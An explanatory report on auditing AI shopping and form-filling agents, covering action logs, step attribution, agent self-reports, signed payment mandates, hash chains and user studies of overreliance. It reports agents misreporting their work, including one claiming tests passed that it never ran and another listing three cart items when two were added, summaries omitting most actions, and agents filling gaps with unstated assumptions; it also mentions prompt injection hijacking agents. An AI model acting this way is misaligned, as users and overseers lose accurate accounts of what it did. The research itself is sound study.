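| Check: a page the agent loaded gave Friday as the delivery date | Passed |
| Check: the clear-access answer has a source | Failed: neither the user nor any document supplied it |
| Check: the log supports every stated fact | Passed, after the removal of a claim about the energy rating |
| Check: reruns on the saved page | Agent bought this machine in 70 of 100 runs with the badge and 40 of 100 without it |

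Ordinary software can check the price and, if the page was saved, the delivery date. These checks take little enough computing to run on every purchase. Of the items in the packet, only the reruns give direct evidence of why the agent chose this listing, but they require 200 more runs, so a company would probably save them for disputes.

The researchers list replaying a run as a possible check, but in their own experiments on agents they relied on the judge's scores. They leave testing with human readers to future work.

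### Tracing an action back to an earlier step

Attribution methods can score each earlier step of an agent's run for its influence on a later action, rather than scoring the words in one input. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing such methods. The benchmark contains 1,351 runs, each with one action to explain and a label identifying the earlier step that mainly caused it. Most of the runs come from security tests in which someone tries to trick an agent into doing harm.

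They tried two simple methods, both based on the probability that a language model gives to the action. Incremental attribution adds the steps in order and measures how much each one raises that probability:

sᵢ = log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ) − log p(y | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Leave-one-out attribution starts from the complete record and measures how far the probability falls when one step is missing:

sᵢ = [log p(y | all steps) − log p(y | all steps except cᵢ)] / |y|

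Here y is the action, c₁ to cᵢ are the steps before it, and |y| is the action's length in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

The two methods can disagree about the same run. Suppose an agent reads the results page, then the product page, and then adds the £429 machine to the cart. For simplicity, we treat this action as a single token. The model gives it a probability of 0.02 after the user's request, 0.20 after the results page and 0.30 after the product page. Incremental attribution gives the results page a score of log(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 and the product page a score of log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, so the results page appears to be the main cause.

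Now suppose the product page repeats most of the results page, including the badge. Removing the results page then lowers the probability only from 0.30 to 0.27, a leave-one-out score of 0.11. The product page still scores 0.41 and now appears to be the main cause. Leave-one-out underrates the results page, where the agent first saw the badge, because the product page contains the same information.

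| Action to explain | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step towards the user's goal | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal to do something unsafe | 15% | 70% |
| All | 37% | 54% |

*Share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled cause first, according to Chen and colleagues.*

Both methods did worse when other steps came between the cause and the action. In these cases, for ordinary steps towards the user's goal, incremental attribution found the cause 47% of the time and leave-one-out 12%. The table's figures of 62% and 37% are higher partly because they include 117 runs with only two candidates, where both methods always chose correctly.

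A shopping agent may read dozens of pages before it buys, so neither method can yet settle a dispute. The labels are also imperfect, since language models helped write them and the researchers accept that some runs have other plausible explanations.

A method that matched every label in the benchmark might still not answer a shopper's question. In the paper's example of an ordinary task, the labelled cause is the user's own request. But someone who asks why the agent bought the £429 washing machine already knows that they asked for a washing machine. They want to know why the agent chose it over the £389 one, and the benchmark doesn't test such contrastive questions.

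### How much a self-report leaves out

Most users will see the agent's closing summary and never open the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of the log such summaries contain, using 5,851 sessions in which software developers had given real work to coding agents. The agents took 355,942 actions in total.

Their main measure is omission, the share of logged actions that nothing in the report refers to:

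Om(L, R) = 1 − (actions in L that some claim in R refers to) / (all actions in L)

Omission is the share of logged actions that the report does not refer to. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. If each claim refers to a different action, omission is 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. The average across sessions was 0.906, so on average a report referred to about one action in eleven.

The researchers also gave a language model each report on its own and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent must have taken, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list against the log with F1, which penalises both missing and invented items and reaches 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.202, so the reports alone were a poor guide to the kinds of action in the logs.

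Reports were nearly as incomplete when the work went well. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is weak evidence that something went wrong.

The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan. When an agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in its report usually matched the log at least as closely as it matched the plan. The measure covers only the order of six broad kinds of action, so it doesn't prove that the reports contained false statements. But if shopping agents have the same tendency, an agent that planned to compare three retailers and then searched only one might still describe its work as a comparison.

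Some reports made claims that the log contradicted or did not support. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. To measure how common this was, the researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of the claims and the human check accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's overall count. This gap is a reason for caution about using one language model to audit another. Chaduvula and colleagues report no comparable human check of the judge behind their airline figures.

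The omission figure may not apply to shopping, because all the sessions involved coding and 83% came from one product, Claude Code. The researchers looked for other kinds of agent to study, but one large public dataset they considered recorded only taps and screen positions, with no text written by the agent. Shopping runs are often shorter than coding sessions, which would tend to lower omission.

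Omission also counts every action equally. If an agent takes 20 actions to buy a washing machine, a report that covers the five decisions that matter has an omission score of 0.75, and so does one that covers five trivial actions and leaves out the clear-access declaration. For shopping, a better measure would count only decisions that could have changed what the user paid, received or declared.

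### Signing a purchase, step by step

A log shows that the agent paid, but not that the user had agreed to the payment. Payment companies have designed signed mandates to record that agreement. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

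Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase: a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. When the user is present, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop sends back a signed checkout with the goods, the price and its terms.
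2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet app. This screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
3. The screen shows the user what the mandates contain. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details. The company checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
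5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which confirms that the mandate matches the checkout it signed and then takes the payment.
6. The shop and its payment processor each sign a receipt, whether the purchase went through or not.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits instead of naming a final cart. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check the cart and the payment against the limits. The agent may not try a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first, which prevents duplicate purchases.

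AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page hijacks a model. If a malicious page causes the agent to choose a poor product, the mandate's limits cap the loss but don't prevent the poor choice.

AP2's standard limits would not fully capture the washing-machine request. *Checkout Mandate* defines two limits, a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable items by product code, so "any washing machine" would have to become a list of particular models before the user signed. Payment mandates can set a maximum price of £450, but neither mandate has a standard limit for delivery by Friday. Companies can define new limits, and a shop that is unsure what the user wants can require confirmation.

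The agent also drafts the limits. If it misunderstands the request and the user approves the draft without reading it, the signed record will contain the wrong instructions even though the signature is valid.

### What the bank sees

The companies handling the payment receive much less information than the shop. AP2's *Payment Mandate* contains the seller, the amount, the payment method and a code that identifies the checkout, but it does not list the goods. It may also contain fraud signals and a payment date. For the washing machine, the bank could see that £429 was paid to a particular marketplace with a particular card, and confirm that this was within the limit the user had signed.

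A signed payment record may not have been signed by the user. AP2 accepts a signature from the user's own digital credential, typically one issued by a bank, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign on the user's behalf. In the second case, a shop that accepts the signature is trusting the company's word that the user agreed. That trust may be reasonable if the company is large and regulated, but the signature is weak evidence in a dispute between the user and that company.

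### Where the other schemes differ

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the exchange between an agent and a shop, including the checkout, and can use AP2 for proof of authorisation. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (version of 25 August 2026) places the shop's signature inside the checkout mandate, so whoever signs for the user also signs the shop's exact terms. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, neither can return to an ordinary checkout, and the shop must refuse any order without one. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the protection by leaving the mandate out.

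The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, connects an assistant such as ChatGPT to the shop's own checkout. Stripe issues a payment token that limits the agent to one seller and a maximum amount, but the token is weaker evidence of what the user asked for than a mandate listing the goods.

The designs that the card networks first presented in 2025 concentrated on identifying the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents card tokens that let the bank recognise a payment as an agent's. A shop or bank can therefore know which agent made a purchase but still have little evidence of the user's instructions.

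EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standard, is developing a way for companies in a card payment to find out what the consumer authorised, information that shops, banks and card networks don't routinely exchange today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Still, any single protocol is unlikely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), so for the next few years the proof available to a user will probably depend on which agent, shop and card they used.

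### How chained hashes expose a changed log

A company that faces a complaint might be tempted to edit its log. A chain of hashes makes such editing detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

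Here eₙ is the nth entry in the log, hₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function.

A toy version starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits.

| Original entry | Fingerprint | Edited entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded 8 listings | 08 | Loaded 8 listings | 08 |
| Opened listing 3 | 59 | Opened listing 5 | 61 |
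| Paid £429 | 42 | Paid £429 | 56 |

Someone has changed the second entry but not the third, and both fingerprints are different. Anyone who noted the original final fingerprint, 42, can tell that the log has changed. A forger could easily get around this toy rule by finding other entries whose final fingerprint is also 42, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

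The chain doesn't protect against tampering if the company holds the only copy, because the company can edit an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. Someone else has to keep the final fingerprint, or at least sign and date it. The chain also can't show that an entry was false when the software wrote it, or that the software never recorded an action.

AP2 links its records in a similar way and spreads them among several parties. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the shop's signed checkout, and each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers. If the user has signed open mandates, the closed ones contain their hashes too. In a dispute, whoever checks the records recalculates the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. If the shop had changed the price afterwards, its checkout would no longer match the hash in the bank's payment mandate.

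This protects the terms of the purchase, but AP2 doesn't record which shops the agent visited or what else it considered. An action log needs its own chain. The chain's final fingerprint could go to the user or the payment company at the time of purchase, before anyone knows whether there will be a dispute.

### What each record proves

Yokota (2026), in *When AI Helps You Shop, How Do You Confirm an Order*, points out that a product appearing on the screen, a person deciding to buy it and a seller receiving the order are different events. They are easy to confuse when someone buys through an agent, and action logs and signed payment records each cover only some of them.

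| Record | What it can establish for the £429 machine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action log with saved pages | The agent saw eight listings, opened the third, ticked the clear-access box and paid | Whether the user agreed; why the third listing won |
| Checkout mandate | Someone entitled to sign for the user approved this machine, or limits that it met, on the shop's signed terms | What else the agent looked at; whether the user read the terms |
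| Payment mandate | The signer authorised £429 to this seller by this card | What the seller supplied in return |
| Receipts | The shop accepted the order and the payment went through | Whether the machine arrived |

If the machine arrives on Monday instead of Friday, the shop's signed checkout may settle who is at fault, but only if it includes the delivery date. AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to other standards, and its own sample describes delivery only as "Standard Shipping". If the date is missing, the action log may be better evidence, provided it has a saved copy of the page that gave Friday as the delivery date.

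None of these records explains why the agent chose the £429 machine over the £389 one. Both could have met the limits in the mandate, and the log shows only the click. If the log includes saved pages, someone can at least rerun the agent with and without the badge, which isn't possible with a log of only clicks and payments.

### Privacy, access and custody

Detailed logs can expose people's private lives. A shopping log can reveal an address, a budget and a medical condition. A form-filling agent that searched a user's email for earlier insurance claims might leave copies of those emails in its log. A complete record of everything the agent saw gives auditors good evidence, but thieves and advertisers would also want it.

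AP2 divides payment records into a checkout mandate, which goes to the shop, and a payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, so neither side needs the other's details. A shared hash lets someone match the two mandates in a dispute.

The agent can also hide parts of a mandate from the company that receives it. Suppose the user has approved three shops. The open mandate contains a hash in place of each shop's name, and the agent reveals only the name of the shop it is buying from. That shop can check that it is on the list without learning which other shops are on it. The screen that creates the mandate may add decoy hashes to conceal how many shops are on the list.

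Hashes alone would not keep this information secret, because a bank could hash every likely purchase from a shop and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires random data in the hidden parts of each mandate, and recommends a type of signature that adds randomness to the shop's checkout. Without the random data, the bank has no practical way to test its guesses.

These measures protect users from shops and banks, but not from the company running the agent, which may see the whole run. They also don't cover the action log, which holds most of the private material. AP2's specification excludes rules on how long to keep mandates and how to retrieve them in a dispute. It suggests only that an automatic way to request a checkout mandate, using the code in the payment mandate, would be useful. UCP's specification notes that someone may need to check a mandate months after the purchase, but its mandate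 rules don't set how long to keep one.

The same techniques could make action logs less intrusive. The software could mix random data into each entry, hash the result and build the chain from those hashes. The company could then show an auditor the entry about the clear-access box without revealing the user's emails, and the auditor could confirm that the entry was part of the original log. The company could also delete the text of old entries without breaking the chain, as long as it kept their hashes.

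Who keeps the log matters as much as the cryptography. The company that runs the agent is the obvious choice, but it may earn commission on the purchases and be the target of any complaint. Giving the user a copy would reduce this conflict of interest and let the user decide what to show a bank or regulator, although many people would lose the file or never look at it.

If a company deletes a saved page, it can't rerun the agent on that page, even if it keeps a hash that can prove the page existed. How long it should keep pages therefore depends on how long a mistake can stay hidden. For a washing machine purchase, the company could probably delete the pages once the time for returns and complaints has passed. A wrong answer on an insurance form may matter years later, so the company could delete most of the run and keep only the answers it submitted and the source of each. Any legal duty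 to keep records would override such a schedule.

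## Experiments with people who must judge an agent's work or advice

A saved log protects a user only if someone reads it and notices what is wrong. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's wrong output. They measure it by showing people a mix of right and wrong outputs and counting how many wrong ones people accept. They also count the right outputs people reject, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error but still be a poor judge.

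### Mistakes that slipped past the user

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its interface shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave the agent three tasks to work on at once. They could edit its plan, take over the browser or make it try again. The researchers checked whether the person and agent together got each task right.

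| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed food order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant read and believed it. The cart held only two, which the participant would have seen by checking it. The log was the agent's own description of its actions, so it was closer to a self-report than to an action log.

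The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, where the aquarium is. This is the same kind of mistake as ticking the clear-access box for the washing machine, because in both cases the agent fills a gap in the request and carries on.

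Some participants saw a problem and accepted it. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it. Another got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The study had no group working without the agent, so it can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes alone.

People new to agents may not realise that one has stopped working. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 first-time users try two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a three-day holiday. The researchers had picked tasks they knew to be simple and doable, but 14 of the 31 users encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot.

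Operator generally froze at such moments without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Users also found the agents' logs hard to follow, because the important steps were buried in dense text that all looked the same. Yet they gave the agents average usability ratings of 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and task. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that users know what an agent did.

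### Three ways to summarise a run

If the full record is too long to read, the obvious remedy is a summary. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three designs on 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short paragraph gave the answer and how the agent had reached it, and its underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots.
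- **Specification:** a checklist showed which requirements the answer met, and a second list gave the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct. Every design came with two wrong answers and one right one, and the agent's full record was always available.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
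|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds | 2.75 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds | 2.17 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds | 2.08 |

*Counts worked out from percentages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Participants ranked the three designs and the original screen.*

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart can show that an agent went to the right website and opened the right directory, but not that it then read the wrong line. Others were reassured just by having evidence to look at, and some of them did not open all of it.

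Participants liked the specification's list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Another participant ranked the design first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs suggested unjustified confidence.

The ranking of the designs is less certain than the table suggests. The study used different tasks for each design, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer on the specification, partly because they kept returning to the full record to understand the context. The extra time may have helped them as much as the checklist did. The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly described a requirement as met, the checklist showed it as met.

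### A faster check that caught no more errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record, so that clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight runs, four on the ordinary screen and four on the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary screen | New screen | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
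|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all runs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the participant missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*From figures by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.*

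Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare seconds with points on a confidence scale:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

- M₁ and M₂ are the two averages.
- s is the standard deviation, pooled across both conditions.
- J = 1 − 3 ÷ (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1) is a correction that shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations.

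When participants caught an error, they took on average 41.2 seconds less on the new screen, with a pooled standard deviation of 61.7 seconds. The difference divided by the standard deviation is −0.667. Correcting for the small sample of 13 caught errors on each screen (J = 0.968) gives Hedges' g = −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. The two additional correct judgements with the new screen came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. The new screen helped people find errors sooner, but those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks raised this confidence, since some ticks marked requirements that the agent had only described as met.

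With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The true effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the true time saved on caught errors could be zero. Each participant also contributed several judgements, so the evidence is weaker than 48 runs per screen suggests. As a rough guide, an experiment with two separate groups needs nearly 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. An experiment in which everyone tries both versions needs fewer people, but still more than 12.

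Small studies are much better at showing how people make mistakes than how often they make them. Six participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, and a designer can act on that without knowing exactly how common it is. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. In the third study they could also redo the task in a browser, and many did, which may have hidden a real difference between the screens. Several said they would never redo a task this way in everyday life.

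### How often an agent should stop and ask

Users in these studies checked the agent's work after it had finished, but an agent can also pause partway and ask whether everything is right so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including travel booking and filling a shopping cart. Almost everyone looked at the result, searched the steps from the beginning if it seemed wrong, told the agent what to correct, and then waited while it redid the work. The most common fault was again that the agent's description didn't match what it did. For example, one agent reported clicking 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

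Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula for scheduling checks. Let pₘ be the chance that the agent gets step m right. If the user has confirmed everything up to step i, the chance that the first error comes at step m is:

P(m) = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

If the next check comes after step j, the expected time needed to finish the task correctly is:

T(i, j) = cⱼ + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σₘ P(m) × [Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + T*(m − 1)]

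- cⱼ is the time the user takes to confirm step j.
- Dₘ is the time spent looking through the steps until the error at step m turns up.
- Fₘ is the time it takes to tell the agent what went wrong.
- Rₘ is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.
- T*(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end, with later checks in the best places.

A program starts at the last step, works backwards, and finds the j that makes T smallest for each i.

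The shopping task had eight steps. The agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each step right, so it would get all eight right only 34% of the time (0.875⁸). Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 cuts this to three steps and 60 seconds. If the agent goes wrong at step 7 instead, it must redo two steps either way, so the earlier check only adds to the user's time.

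In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried both scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, with the largest saving in shopping, at 17.4%. As the formula suggests, the effect depended heavily on when the error occurred. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when it came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

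These savings come from an experiment in which six of the seven runs each person saw contained an error. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete 92% of eight-step tasks without a mistake, so most pauses would waste time. The experiment measured speed and preference, but not whether people noticed more errors.

The formula counts only time, which is its main weakness for shopping and forms. A wrong answer on an insurance application takes seconds to correct before the agent submits it but could cost thousands of pounds afterwards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions count money and risk, and that some high-stakes actions always require a check, however accurate the agent is. Users' instincts are a poor guide to where checks belong. Participants expected shopping to need few because it seemed trivial, but the agent often failed at it.

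Jang and Sundar propose that an agent should set out its plan before it starts. The benefit of catching errors early also supports this proposal, since misreading the request is the earliest error an agent can make.

### Explaining credit and insurance decisions

In a survey published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, 16% of consumers used AI to support their personal finances. They mostly used it to summarise, explain and compare, not to make decisions for them. The finance experiments therefore tested whether people could judge advice or a decision, whereas the web studies tested whether they could check completed work.

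European law requires sellers of life insurance plans to explain a recommendation in terms of the client's characteristics. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) tested whether such explanations help in *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*. They interviewed French consumers and regulators, then built a simplified robo-advisor, a program that recommends financial products. In a large online experiment, some people saw only its recommendation. Others also saw which of the client's characteristics had led to it, presented either mostly in text or mostly in graphics.

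These explanations did not improve people's understanding, or their ability to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, compared with no explanation. The text version increased trust, sometimes to the user's detriment. A sentence such as "We chose this plan because you are 34 and want to save for retirement" may sound attentive, but a client who knows little about insurance can't tell whether those facts justify the plan.

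*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the FCA that tested whether people could spot faulty credit decisions. The researchers showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications each. Participants imagined being the applicant, treated the profile as accurate, and decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. They earned money for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed.

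The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four kinds of explanation:

- all the data available to the algorithm;
- only the features that mattered to its decisions;
- a combination of the two;
- the combination plus the exact rule that decided whether the applicant was creditworthy.

On average, people judged the algorithm's decisions best with the plain list of data. The list helped them notice flawed logic, such as the algorithm ignoring a relevant fact about the applicant, but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident that they could challenge its decisions, but on average they judged those decisions less well.

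Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. More information may make the error harder to notice, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in a similar experiment in 2021. Or a person who sees the rule may check that the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. The second possibility closely resembles what happened with the flowchart readers who approved of a reasonable process.

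This result is stronger evidence than the web studies because the experiment was larger. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the team planned for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and used a stricter significance threshold because it was making three main comparisons. But every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. The algorithm was also simplified, and the applicants were fictional. Someone whose own loan application has failed knows their income without looking it up, and would probably notice a wrong figure more easily.

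The finding about incorrect data is relevant to agents that fill in forms. For example, a wrong "none" under earlier insurance claims may be harder to spot on a screen that lists all 40 answers before submission than in a list of the three answers the agent had to guess.

### Good and bad advice that felt the same

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can tell when investment advice fits them. They recruited 64 people interested in investing and had usable data from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short text, for example one who wanted stable returns and regular dividends. A chatbot asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares, which the participant ranked.

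In one part of the study, 29 people tried two versions of the chatbot. One used the preferences it had collected, and the other gave everyone generic information. A financial expert had scored each share by how many of the investor's three preferences it met, which gave a correct ranking. The researchers compared the participants' rankings with it using Spearman's rho:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

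Here n is the number of shares and d is the difference between a share's positions in the two rankings. With four shares and no ties, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd² ÷ 10. Identical rankings score 1. Swapping the top two gives Σd² = 2 and a score of 0.8, and reversing the whole order gives Σd² = 20 and a score of −1. Random rankings score 0 on average.

| Chatbot | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| Generic | 0.11 |
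| Personalised, everyone | 0.31 |
| Personalised, when it had understood more than half of the preferences | 0.48 |
| Personalised, when it had not | −0.23 |

*From figures by Takayanagi and colleagues.*

Personalised advice clearly helped participants when the chatbot had correctly identified the investor's preferences, but when it hadn't, they did worse than they probably would have by ranking the shares at random. Errors were common for one of the three investors, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies. The chatbots recorded 53% of that investor's preferences correctly, compared with 89% for a human expert. Some errors occurred because the participant confused two financial terms, and others because the model overrode what the participant said.

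The participants barely noticed this. On a seven-point scale, they rated the generic chatbot 5.76 and the personalised one 5.72 for how well it understood their needs. Ratings differed significantly on only one of seven such questions, which asked whether the chatbot had provided the financial knowledge they needed. The ratings were almost as close among people whose needs the personalised chatbot had correctly identified, even though their rankings had improved the most.

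The other part of the study, with 31 people, compared two chatbot personalities. Participants were more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89), although their rankings were worse with the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the worse adviser. The preference is fairly well supported, but with so few people and only four shares each, the gap in the rankings could easily be due to chance.

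The chatbots used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably misunderstand fewer investors, but that would not make clients better at noticing its mistakes. Ross and Lo found something similar in a study without human readers. Web search made one model's rationales seem more personal while its portfolios became more alike.

### Trusting a proof and acting on it

If clients can't judge the advice, they might rely on someone else's judgement of the adviser. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested the strongest assurance that computer science offers. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases that someone tries. For a robo-advisor, such a property might be:

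∀x: RiskAverse(x) → LowRisk(f(x))

In words, for every possible client x who is averse to risk, the portfolio f(x) is a low-risk one.

The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an online adviser. The first group had a robo-adviser with no assurance, the second had one certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, and the third had one that supposedly came with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

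| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

*From figures by Tausch and colleagues.*

Neither the certificate nor the proof changed how far people said they trusted the robo-advisor. The paper's title asks whether verification is decisive for investment behaviour, and the data do not show that it is. The differences in the sums invested by the three AI groups were well within what chance would produce, whether the researchers compared averages or ranks. The median was €15,000 higher with the verified version, but the averages for the verified and unassured versions differed by €4,347, while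 the sums people chose had a standard deviation of about €31,000.

Tausch and colleagues were still right to measure trust and behaviour separately. Reported trust accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much people gave the robo-advisors, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. However, the behaviour they measured was hypothetical, with no real money at risk.

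The one clear effect of the assurances was that people with the verified robo-advisor felt they knew more about how it worked, although they had learned very little about how it chose investments. As with the green ticks and the credit algorithm's rule, people felt they understood more but showed no sign of judging better.

At the end, the researchers told participants that their money had either grown by 10% a year over five years or shrunk by 3% a year. This news changed their trust substantially, which the proof had not done. People seem to judge an adviser mainly by results, although luck makes results a poor guide to the quality of investment advice.

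### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations can still help, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found in their 2023 study, *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it for the point that people check less when checking is laborious. On this view, people rely too much on AI partly because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort, and the remedy is to make checking easier.

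A rough calculation shows how the time a check takes affects whether it is worth doing. Suppose one purchase in 20 contains a mistake worth £40, and a user who checks will catch it 13 times in 24, as participants did in the third web study. The check is then worth 1/20 × 13/24 × £40, or about £1.08. For someone who values their time at £12 an hour, a four-minute check takes 80p of time and is barely worth doing, while a 30-second check takes 10p and is clearly worth doing. If an insurance form has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a mistake that could cost £5,000, the four-minute check is worth about £27.

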